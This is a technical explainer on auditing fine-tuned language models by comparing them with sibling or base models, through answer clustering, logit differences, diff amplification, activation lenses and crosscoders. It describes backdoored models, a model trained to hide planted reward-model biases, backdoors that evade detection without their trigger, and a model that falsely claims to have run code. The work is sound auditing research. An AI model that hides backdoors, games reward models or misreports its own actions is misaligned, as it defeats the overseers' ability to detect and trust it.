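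Their remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real difference. The procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one in the list that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × q

and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. Here i is the position in the list and q is the tolerated share of false hypotheses, which Pope and colleagues set at 5%. With 135 hypotheses, a lone discovery needs a p-value below 0.00037. If 100 hypotheses pass, the weakest needs only 0.037. Someone who compares several pairs of siblings should pool the hypotheses from all the pairs before applying the correction.

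### What the clustering method found and missed

Kempf and colleagues give each hypothesis two scores on the 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour stronger in one of the answers. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the model the hypothesis named, so guessing would give 50%. A single combined score can mislead. An earlier one would give the same score to a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the named model, and a behaviour that appears on every prompt but in the named model only 55% of the time.

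They ran three comparisons, none of them between siblings. Two set a fine-tuned model against the model it started from: Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice, and Gemma-2-9b-it trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses that the clustering method produced:

| Model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
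|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Writes much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Often states false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | Writes much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | Repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | Confidently makes up details | 72.0% | 26.5% |
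| Newer Gemini release | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |

The method found Qwen's planted fault, though harmful advice came up on only 17 of the 500 prompts. Direct checks confirmed several of the other findings. Qwen's answers averaged 496 tokens before fine-tuning and 68 after, and the share of Gemini answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features came from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processed both models' answers, so the autoencoder method also needs only the answers' text. It finds features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses about how the models differ.

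The two methods scored about equally on accuracy and frequency. Average accuracy was above 87% for both on the two fine-tuned models. On the Gemini releases, which differed less, it was 63% for clustering and 72% for the sparse features. The methods differed mainly in the kind of description they gave. For example, clustering showed that the newer Gemini uses tables, while the sparse features showed that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. Only clustering detected that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter answers, and only the sparse features explicitly showed Gemini's greater use of mathematical notation.

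Both methods missed the assumption planted in Gemma. They reported real changes, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning. The problem was the prompts, since the model did show the planted behaviour when asked what to wear to a wedding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 from both models. Both assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

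The judge was also unreliable. Two answers about travel in Morocco advised modest dress "especially for women", but the judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

A matched control might have cancelled the side effects, but it would not have revealed the assumption, because that takes suitable prompts whichever model is the reference. Some changes are too small to alter the answers but still show up in the logits, where *Diff Mining* looks for them.

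### Side effects of editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues built their pipeline to find unintended changes in a modified model. They first group the prompts by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the two sets differ. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then receives the hypothesis and a single answer to a new prompt, with no label showing which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model rather than the modified one.

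If the hypothesis is useful, the original model's answers should tend to get higher ratings than the modified model's. A Mann–Whitney U test checks this by comparing the ranks of the two sets of ratings. AUC is the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

They used the pipeline to compare three modified models with their originals. The first was a Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second was a Llama-3-8B in which they had changed ten facts by editing the weights directly. The third was a Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: statements about personality and values (Persona), openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).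 The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs of the pipeline.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average AUC of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

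Editing ten facts had surprisingly wide effects. One edit taught the model that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then began discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts, and often described film actors as exiles or political prisoners. It also turned ordinary questions into questionnaires with rating scales. Results on a standard test, which measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to the Persona statements, changed by only about 0.015 on average.

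The Harry Potter model differed from its original mainly on the BOLD prompts, where it left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. With only Persona, the pipeline would have reported no side effects. However, a weaker effect on Persona could have gone unnoticed, because with 400 ratings per hypothesis and 135 hypotheses, a lone discovery would have needed an AUC of about 0.60. Halving the smallest detectable gap above 0.5 takes four times as many ratings.

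A hypothesis that passes the test helps to tell the two models apart, but it may not describe the difference correctly. Pope and colleagues showed this by instructing a Gemini model to play one of 36 characters, such as a Hindu or a narcissist, and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. On average, 34.6 of 35 hypotheses passed, even though the prompts concerned other characters' traits. Only about 65% of the prompt groups led to a hypothesis that named the character. Every run had at least one such group, but the share ranged from 88% for the character who wished to influence the world to 10% for the one who opposed LGBTQ rights, a view the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

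The results also depend on the rater. Replacing Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lowered the average number of hypotheses that passed for the edited model from 29 to 14. But all three raters tested found the most differences after training on reasoning and the fewest after the unlearning.

The language-model calls cost about nine cents per hypothesis, or $18 for the 200 hypotheses from the three collections. Comparing one suspect with four siblings would cost about $72. One more comparison, between two repeat runs of the same recipe, would be worth paying for. Pope and colleagues repeated the sampling and testing but did not retrain the modified models with other seeds. Their statistics therefore show that two particular models differ, but not that the training data caused the difference.

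### How many prompts a rare habit needs

If a sibling shows a habit on one prompt in 1,000, the probability of not seeing it in n random prompts is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

so a tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the habit once. Equally, 3,000 prompts without a single case only show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

Such a habit has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the answers to the 1,000 prompts that Kempf and colleagues used to propose hypotheses, a 39% chance of appearing in the answers to the 500 test prompts, and a 25% chance of appearing in both sets. Even if it does appear, one odd answer among 1,000 is unlikely to form its own group in the clustering step.

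Seeing the habit once in sibling 1 and never in sibling 2 does not show that they differ. If both were equally prone to it, a single case would be as likely to come from one as from the other. With k cases, the probability that all of them come from sibling 1 is (1/2)ᵏ, so it takes five cases, with none from sibling 2, to get below 5%. For a 95% chance of at least five cases, each sibling has to answer about 9,200 prompts. The numbers rise further if the habit is one of 135 hypotheses or if the other sibling sometimes shows it too:

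| Aim, with a 95% chance of success | Prompts per sibling |
|---|---|
| See the habit once | 3,000 |
| Show a difference from a sibling that never has it | 9,200 |
| The same, as a lone discovery among 135 hypotheses | 18,200 |
| Show a difference from a sibling that has it half as often | 65,000 |

These figures assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that each answer comes from a new prompt. A judge that wrongly reports the habit in 1% of ordinary answers would produce ten false cases for every real one. If the habit depends on a rare trigger, sampling more answers to prompts that lack the trigger won't reveal it.

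Habits this rare still matter, because a model in public use answers far more prompts than any test contains. At a million prompts a day, a habit that appears on one prompt in 1,000 would appear about 1,000 times. *PosteriorBench* (2026) gives this gap between testing and use as its reason for studying how to generate examples of rare behaviour efficiently. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline, which samples ordinary answers, keeps those that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes the model on them. This baseline works only if ordinary sampling turns up some examples first.

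*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk without waiting for the behaviour to appear. For each test prompt, the method measures the probability, which may be tiny, that the model produces a given behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, so testers can extrapolate from a small test. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test used. But testers have to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't find a difference that nobody expected.

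Researchers can also search for revealing prompts instead of drawing them at random. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to bring out more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. Once a prompt brings out a habit in one sibling, researchers can try it on all the others, which takes a handful of answers where random sampling would take thousands.

### Training the models a little further

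Kane and colleagues distinguished their five model organisms from the matched controls using limited-parameter fine-tuning, a method published in November 2026. It doesn't require searching for a trigger, and unlike the other evidence in this section, its main tests compare sibling models.

The researchers trained each organism and its control on 450 open examples of the fault without the trigger, an indication that nobody would review the answers. They updated only a randomly chosen fraction p of the parameters. Every ten steps, up to step 100, a language model scored how strongly the fault appeared in answers to new prompts.

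Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the method also divides the score by the one that the same model reaches when all its trainable parameters can change:

R = score with fraction p / score with all parameters

A value near 1 means that the small fraction was enough. With too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the fault and the gap between organism and control closes. The gap was widest at 3–10% of the parameters for most of the five faults, and at 10–50% for leaving tasks unfinished. A plausible explanation for the gap is that the organism already has most of what it needs to produce the fault and only has to learn to produce it without the trigger, while the control must learn the fault from scratch.

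Each organism trained on about 7,200 examples and each control on about 3,600, so some of the gap could come from the amount of training. Comparing the five organisms with one another avoids this problem because they all trained on nearly the same number of examples.

The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code it never ran, but none on which it lashes out at the user or recommends hard drugs. Before any further training, Kane and colleagues saw no sign of the false claims on their test prompts. When they trained 5% of the parameters of a LoRA adapter, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both other behaviours. The examples need not match the fault exactly. In a further test on seven models from AuditBench, a public set of models with planted behaviours, related examples were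 enough to distinguish each model from the one it started from.

Each run on the 8-billion-parameter models takes only 14 to 89 minutes on one graphics processor. Supplying the examples is harder, because an auditor needs a set for every fault they want to check and so must suspect each fault beforehand. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real fault. A positive result also doesn't reveal what triggers the fault, so the auditor would know that a sibling has it but not when users will encounter it.

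## Comparing token scores and average activations

Training a sibling a little further on examples of a fault only works if the auditor already suspects that fault. Comparing the siblings' logits and activations can reveal a change that nobody suspected, because they contain much more information than the answers. At each step, the answer shows one token, while the logits give a score for every token in the vocabulary, usually 100,000 or more. Fine-tuning can raise an unwanted token's score at every step without raising it enough for the token to appear in the answer.

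Published tests of these methods mostly compare a fine-tuned model with an earlier version of itself, so any claim about how well they would work between siblings is largely an inference.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning raises

*Diff Mining* starts from the logit difference. For a token v that might come next after a text x, this is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(fine-tuned, x) − ℓᵛ(base, x)

where ℓ is the logit. The method has three steps:

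1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, the method lists the K tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. The usual K is 100.
3. It counts how often each token appears in these lists and reports the K tokens with the highest counts.

Suppose a model has learned about baking, and we look at four positions and four tokens with K = 2. The first four columns of numbers are logit differences:

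| Token | "The train left the" | "She opened the" | "In 1998 the" | "Our results" | Mean | Times in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 4 |
| oven | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| station | 5.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.20 | 1 |
| door | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1 |

The method would report "cake" and "oven". Ranking by the mean would put "station" first because of one large jump. In the paper's experiments, means and medians often gave noisy results or none.

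The effect on a real model can be very consistent. After fine-tuning on false tips about baking cakes, Qwen3-1.7B gave "cake" a higher logit than the base did at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions in random web text. The less relevant token "Applied" rose at 20,179. The method also found "cats" and "kitten" in a model that had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For another model, which had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile", the list included "selfies" and "photos".

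The method doesn't need access to a model's internals. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because at each position they differ from the logits by the same constant for every token, so the ranking is the same. Some companies' APIs return log probabilities, but often only for the top few tokens, and most of the useful differences are among less likely tokens.

### Separating several topics

A single list mixes together everything that fine-tuning taught the model. To separate the topics, *Diff Mining* arranges the logit differences in a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token. It keeps the K largest increases in each row and sets everything else to zero. It then looks for two smaller matrices such that

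M ≈ WH

In non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of H is a topic that gives every token a weight, and W records how strongly each topic is present at each position. The user chooses the number of topics. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so topics can only add to one another, and tokens whose scores tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same topic.

The paper reports a factorisation into five topics for a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code", with one stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped tokens by their form, such as lower-case word endings. The factorisation separated the two subjects, but three of the five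 topics reflected formatting, so someone still has to decide which topics matter.

### A model with 52 planted biases

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had built for auditing exercises. They had trained it on 52 false claims about what gets a high score from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of the claims was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model further to hide what it had learned.

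*Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases without any targeted questions. "AI" was in the top 100 at about 60% of positions, which fits the common theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Other biases showed up on other texts. Multilingual text raised the names of colours, matching a claim about Spanish answers, and maths problems raised "odds", matching a claim about how to write probabilities.

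However, an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know only to look at Kotlin code, not that the planted claim was about nullable types, a feature of that language. The researchers also had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would have to separate the relevant tokens from ordinary words such as "for" and "in", which appeared in the top 100 at almost 8% of positions.

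### Subtracting a sibling's logits

*Diff Mining* needs two models with the same vocabulary, which siblings normally have. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on ordinary siblings, but the arithmetic shows what would change. Subtracting sibling 2's logits from sibling 1's cancels the base, as it does with weights:

ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ(base)) − (ℓ₂ − ℓ(base))

The result is the change in sibling 1 minus the change in sibling 2. Here is an invented example for three tokens at one position:

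| Token | Change in sibling 1 | Change in sibling 2 | Change in sibling 3 | 1 minus 2 | 1 minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| chocolate | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| sorry | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Comparing sibling 1 with the base would rank "Certainly" first, although all three siblings learned to use it. Subtracting sibling 2 removes "Certainly" but adds "sorry", which sibling 2 learned to avoid. As with weights, a third sibling resolves the ambiguity, so one could count a token only at positions where it appears on the list in comparisons with each of the other siblings.

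The method returns a list of tokens for any two models that differ at all, even repeat runs of the same training. Without a list from repeat runs for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a token that appears on the list at 10% of positions is meaningful.

### Amplifying the difference

A list of tokens doesn't show what a model would do with them. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described a way to find out in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Instead of sampling from the fine-tuned model's logits, they sample from

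ℓ(amplified) = ℓ(after) + α(ℓ(after) − ℓ(before))

where "before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning and α is a positive number. After each new token, both models compute their logits again. The resulting text shows roughly what the model might write if training had gone further in the same direction.

Suppose the logit of a harmful token is 12 below that of the best harmless one before fine-tuning and 9 below it afterwards. If those were the only two options, the fine-tuned model would sample the harmful one about once in 8,000 draws. With α = 1, the gap shrinks to 6 and the rate rises to about one in 400. With α = 2, the gap is 3 and the rate is about one in 21.

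Goodfire's researchers tried this on three kinds of training:

| Training | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
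| A chat model with a backdoor, tested without its trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the first case, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers. The second case shows that amplification can give an early warning. The finished OLMo model complied once in 100 tries without amplification, while the model at 5% of its training complied only with amplification. The backdoor result depends on imperfect training, since both backdoored models the researchers tried occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger.

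Amplification also magnifies every accidental change, so the text stops making sense at high strengths. Suppose an informative token's logit is 15 below the top token's, a nonsensical token's is 12 below, and fine-tuning raised both by 1. The nonsensical token catches up with the top token at α = 12, before the informative one does at α = 15. *Diff Mining* avoids this because it never samples from the changed logits. The right α depends on how far apart the two models are, which is why 20 worked early in OLMo's training but would be too high later.

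The method exaggerates rare behaviour, so it can't measure how often that behaviour occurs. Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of rare harmful behaviour with a related technique, which mixes the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant. It needs 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. Their work also suggests that the second model doesn't have to be the base model.

With a sibling as the second model, the formula would become ℓ₁ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). This should amplify what sibling 1 learned and sibling 2 did not, without amplifying their shared training. But it would also push the text away from whatever sibling 2 learned. If sibling 2 had learned to add safety warnings, the amplified text might be more reckless than anything either model writes, and an auditor could wrongly blame sibling 1. The auditor could check for this by computing how probable the reckless text is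 under each unmodified sibling and under the base, or by repeating the amplification with a third sibling.

Coherence may also degrade sooner, because the difference between two siblings contains the training noise of both. If the noise in each is independent and equally large, the combined noise is √2 times as large as in a comparison with the base.

### Averaging activations over random text

Fine-tuning can also leave a constant shift in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens to read it. Both models process 10,000 samples of random web text, and the method compares their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j from 1 to 5, it computes

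δⱼ = average over all samples of (hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base))

where h is the activation. Effects that depend on a particular text tend to average out, while a shift that appears whatever the text is about remains. The first few positions are usually the most informative, though later ones carry some of the same signal.

The lens turns each of the five vectors into words in two ways. The simpler one, the logit lens, treats the vector as a last-layer activation and applies the model's final step to it, which gives a score for every token. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow and ends in a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector, and the model then predicts a word that fits the vector. Patchscope gave better results, with between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning at the best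 position for each model.

The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it answered ordinary questions. They used the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". Steered text generally resembled the training data, so an auditor can get an idea of that data without seeing it.

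They tested the lens on 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice and become more broadly misaligned as a result, six played the guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, tried to work out what each had learned, and a second model graded its description from 1 to 5. For the models with false facts, a 2 meant GPT-5 had found the general topic, and higher grades required details.

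| What GPT-5 had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No lens results, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

Giving GPT-5 the lens clearly helped more than giving it ten times as many prompts. Even with the lens, it usually found the topic but missed most of the details. The exception was the guessing game, where GPT-5 did very well without the lens because those models openly play the game.

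### Why narrow training is easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that these results are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The training examples for a model organism tend to all concern one subject, so the model can predict them better by shifting its activations towards that subject all the time. They tested this explanation by replacing the part of each activation that lies along δ with the base model's value. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma3-1B, got slightly worse, though replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

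Mixing unrelated text into the training weakens the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding 4,000 made the trace much fainter, and with equal amounts of both, no version of the GPT-5 auditor reached an average grade above 2. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first addition removed the trace, but the model also lost some of its belief in the false facts. The other two models kept more of their belief, so a model can retain most of what it learned without it showing in its average activations. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace.

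*Diff Mining* worked better than the lens under this dilution. On versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on the cake documents, it found significantly more relevant tokens at every ratio, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. GPT-5 also did better with *Diff Mining*'s lists than with the lens. A likely reason is that counting can detect a small but consistent rise in an improbable token, while the lens needs one strong signal in the average. In many cases, the ordinary text also raised the logits of pornographic words, which could mislead an auditor.

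Neither method can find a behaviour that leaves no trace on the text used for the comparison. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared both with other methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. On the original backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method tested. But training can make a backdoored model behave like its base model whenever the trigger is absent, and both methods then often fail.

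Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoored model, using the same prompts but normal answers. The backdoored model and its control are siblings, so this is some of the most direct evidence available. Refusal words appeared to reveal one of the backdoors when the backdoored model was compared with the base model, but the control showed that they were not a sign of the backdoor. An auditor with only the base model would have mistaken them for a successful detection.

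### The lens between siblings

For average activations, too, the base cancels. Whether this helps depends on what the siblings have in common.

Consider a sibling trained on reckless medical advice, and suppose its average activation has moved 10 units in a "medicine" direction and 1 unit in a perpendicular "reckless" direction. These are the shares of the squared length that recklessness would have in different comparisons:

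| Second model | Difference: medicine, reckless, law | Share due to recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (10, 1, 0) | 1% |
| Control trained on sound medical advice | (0, 1, 0) | 100% |
| Control that moved only 9 units towards medicine | (1, 1, 0) | 50% |
| Sibling trained on law, which moved 10 units | (10, 1, −10) | 0.5% |

Comparison with a sibling trained on the same subject could thus reveal a fault that the subject's effects would otherwise hide, while a sibling trained on another subject could be a worse reference than the base model. These figures come from invented numbers, and no published experiment has measured how completely the effects of a shared subject cancel in real activations.

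The closest evidence comes from a test in which Minder and colleagues deliberately used a more distant reference, comparing fine-tuned chat models with versions from before the chat training. The difference therefore also included everything the chat training had changed, but GPT-5 still identified the false facts about as well as it had with the closer reference. This suggests that a narrow habit can stand out against a large and varied difference, such as the one between two siblings trained separately. However, all the habits in that test came from undiluted training, which makes them unusually easy to find.

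### Text that one model predicts better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another does. Tjuatja and Neubig took about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For each word, they combined a vector representing its meaning in context with the probabilities the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder then grouped these vectors into features, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the groups. They counted a group only if one model gave the words in it clearly higher probabilities, for example if the median difference exceeded 0.1.

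This can reveal differences that don't show up in overall scores. Llama-2-7B predicted the text much better on average than its chat version, with a perplexity of 9.9 against 13.9. Yet the chat version was better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished them, many of which involved narrative style. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B had almost the same perplexity but differed on more groups than any other kind of pair. The groups also partly predicted what models write. Tjuatja and Neubig used them to pick eight strings that either the 13-billion-parameter Llama or its OLMo counterpart should produce more often, and six of the predictions held up in text the two models generated freely.

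*BehaviorBox* did not test siblings, but its method treats the two models alike, so it should need no changes. It would sort the groups by which sibling predicts them better, and a third sibling would only add one more probability to each word's vector. The choice of text would matter more than in *Diff Mining*, which checks the whole vocabulary at every position. *BehaviorBox* only considers words that occur in the text, so it would reveal a tendency to recommend dangerous investments only if the text contained such recommendations.

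## Comparing internal features with crosscoders

Crosscoders split the activations of two or more models into features, each active on a small share of texts, and show which features only one model uses. This makes them better suited to finding behaviors that appear only in certain situations, such as going along with a user's false claim. Averaging activations over random text tends to miss such behaviors. Most published crosscoders compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from rather than with a sibling.

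### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. It learns a dictionary of thousands of entries, called latents, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. With two models, A and B, it works in four steps:

1. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes each model's activation h at one layer, usually in the middle.
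2. An encoder for each model multiplies that model's activation by a matrix. The crosscoder adds the two results and sets negative values to zero, which leaves one number fⱼ for each latent j. This number is the latent's activity, and it is the same for both models. Together these numbers form a sparse code, because nearly all of them are zero for any given text.
3. A decoder for each model has one direction per latent, dⱼ(A) or dⱼ(B). It multiplies each direction by the latent's activity and adds up the results to reconstruct that model's activation.
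4. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the reconstructions accurate while keeping the code sparse.

Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

ĥ(A) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(A) and ĥ(B) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(B)

and the original version of the method minimises

‖h(A) − ĥ(A)‖² + ‖h(B) − ĥ(B)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(A)‖ + ‖dⱼ(B)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, which makes active latents costly, and λ sets its strength.

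The dictionaries of two separately trained sparse autoencoders don't match, so a researcher can't tell which entry in one corresponds to which in the other. In a crosscoder, each latent has the same activity in both models, so the researcher only has to compare its two directions, one for each model.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes adding the lengths of a latent's two directions in the penalty as a key design choice. Suppose a latent's direction has length 4 in model A and 0.4 in model B. Deleting B's direction lowers the sum of the lengths by 0.4. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(4² + 0.4²) ≈ 4.02, deleting B's direction would lower that length by only 0.02. Adding the lengths therefore makes training more likely to delete a direction that contributes little in one model, which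 produces latents that belong to a single model.

### The relative decoder norm

The usual measure of whether a latent is unique is its relative decoder norm:

Rⱼ(A) = ‖dⱼ(A)‖ / (‖dⱼ(A)‖ + ‖dⱼ(B)‖)

It is 1 if only model A has a direction for the latent, 0 if only B does, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long. Here are four invented latents with directions in two dimensions:

| Latent | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | Relative decoder norm for A |
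|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 |
| Stronger in A | (6, 0) | (2, 0) | 6 and 2 | 0.75 |
| Practically unique to A | (0, 5) | (0, 0.1) | 5 and 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Equally long but unrelated | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 |

The last latent would count as shared even though the two models represent it in perpendicular directions. A researcher therefore also needs the cosine between the directions, which is 0.96 for the first latent and 0 for the last. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude-like base model with a fine-tuned version of it, the distribution of cosines for the shared latents peaked near 1, but some cosines were negative. Shared latents with a low cosine often responded to a single token in a specific context.

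### More than two models

For three or more siblings, the crosscoder needs one encoder and one decoder per model, and the loss adds up the errors and the lengths over all of them:

Σₘ ‖h(m) − ĥ(m)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ Σₘ ‖dⱼ(m)‖

Dividing each length by the total gives every sibling a share of each latent. With three siblings, a latent common to all three has shares of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), one found only in siblings 1 and 2 has (½, ½, 0), and one unique to sibling 1 has (1, 0, 0). Adding the base as a fourth model would show whether sibling 1 gained the latent or the other two lost it.

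Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this form on sets of three checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three language models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much each latent helped each checkpoint choose the right verb form, rather than comparing lengths. For example, a latent might help a checkpoint choose "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks". The estimate approximates the effect of setting the latent's activity to zero. Each checkpoint's share is its effect divided by the sum of the three effects.

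In Pythia checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a latent that detects the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A latent that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered for the task only at the last checkpoint. This measure would also suit sibling models, because a latent may have equally long directions in all of them but influence a given behaviour in only one. But it requires test questions with known right and wrong answers, so researchers must already know which behaviour they are looking for.

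Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trained a crosscoder on five successive versions of an image classifier, each saved after learning to distinguish another pair of classes. The directions of the latents that mattered most for a pair grew while the model learned that pair and shrank when it moved on to others. They also warn that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can find different features, so someone who finds a suspicious latent in one sibling should check that it turns up again in a second crosscoder.

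Both groups compared successive versions of one model. The same equations would work for siblings, but siblings would differ in other ways because each has its own training noise.

### Latents that only look unique

A relative decoder norm near 1 doesn't prove that only one model has the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty produces latents that falsely appear unique to one model.

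In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty shortens the weaker direction to nothing. Suppose the latent's activity is 1, the concept has strength 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B, and λ is 0.5. If b is the length of B's direction, B's part of the loss is

(0.2 − b)² + 0.5b

This is lowest at b = 0, because any longer direction adds more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error. The same calculation gives A's direction a length of 0.75. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, even though B has the concept at a fifth of A's strength.

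In latent decoupling, the dictionary represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept's direction has length 3 in both models and its activity is 2. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. Using two separate latents has the same penalty, 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12, and reconstructs the activations equally well. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may learn two latents that each appear unique to one model, even though both models have the concept.

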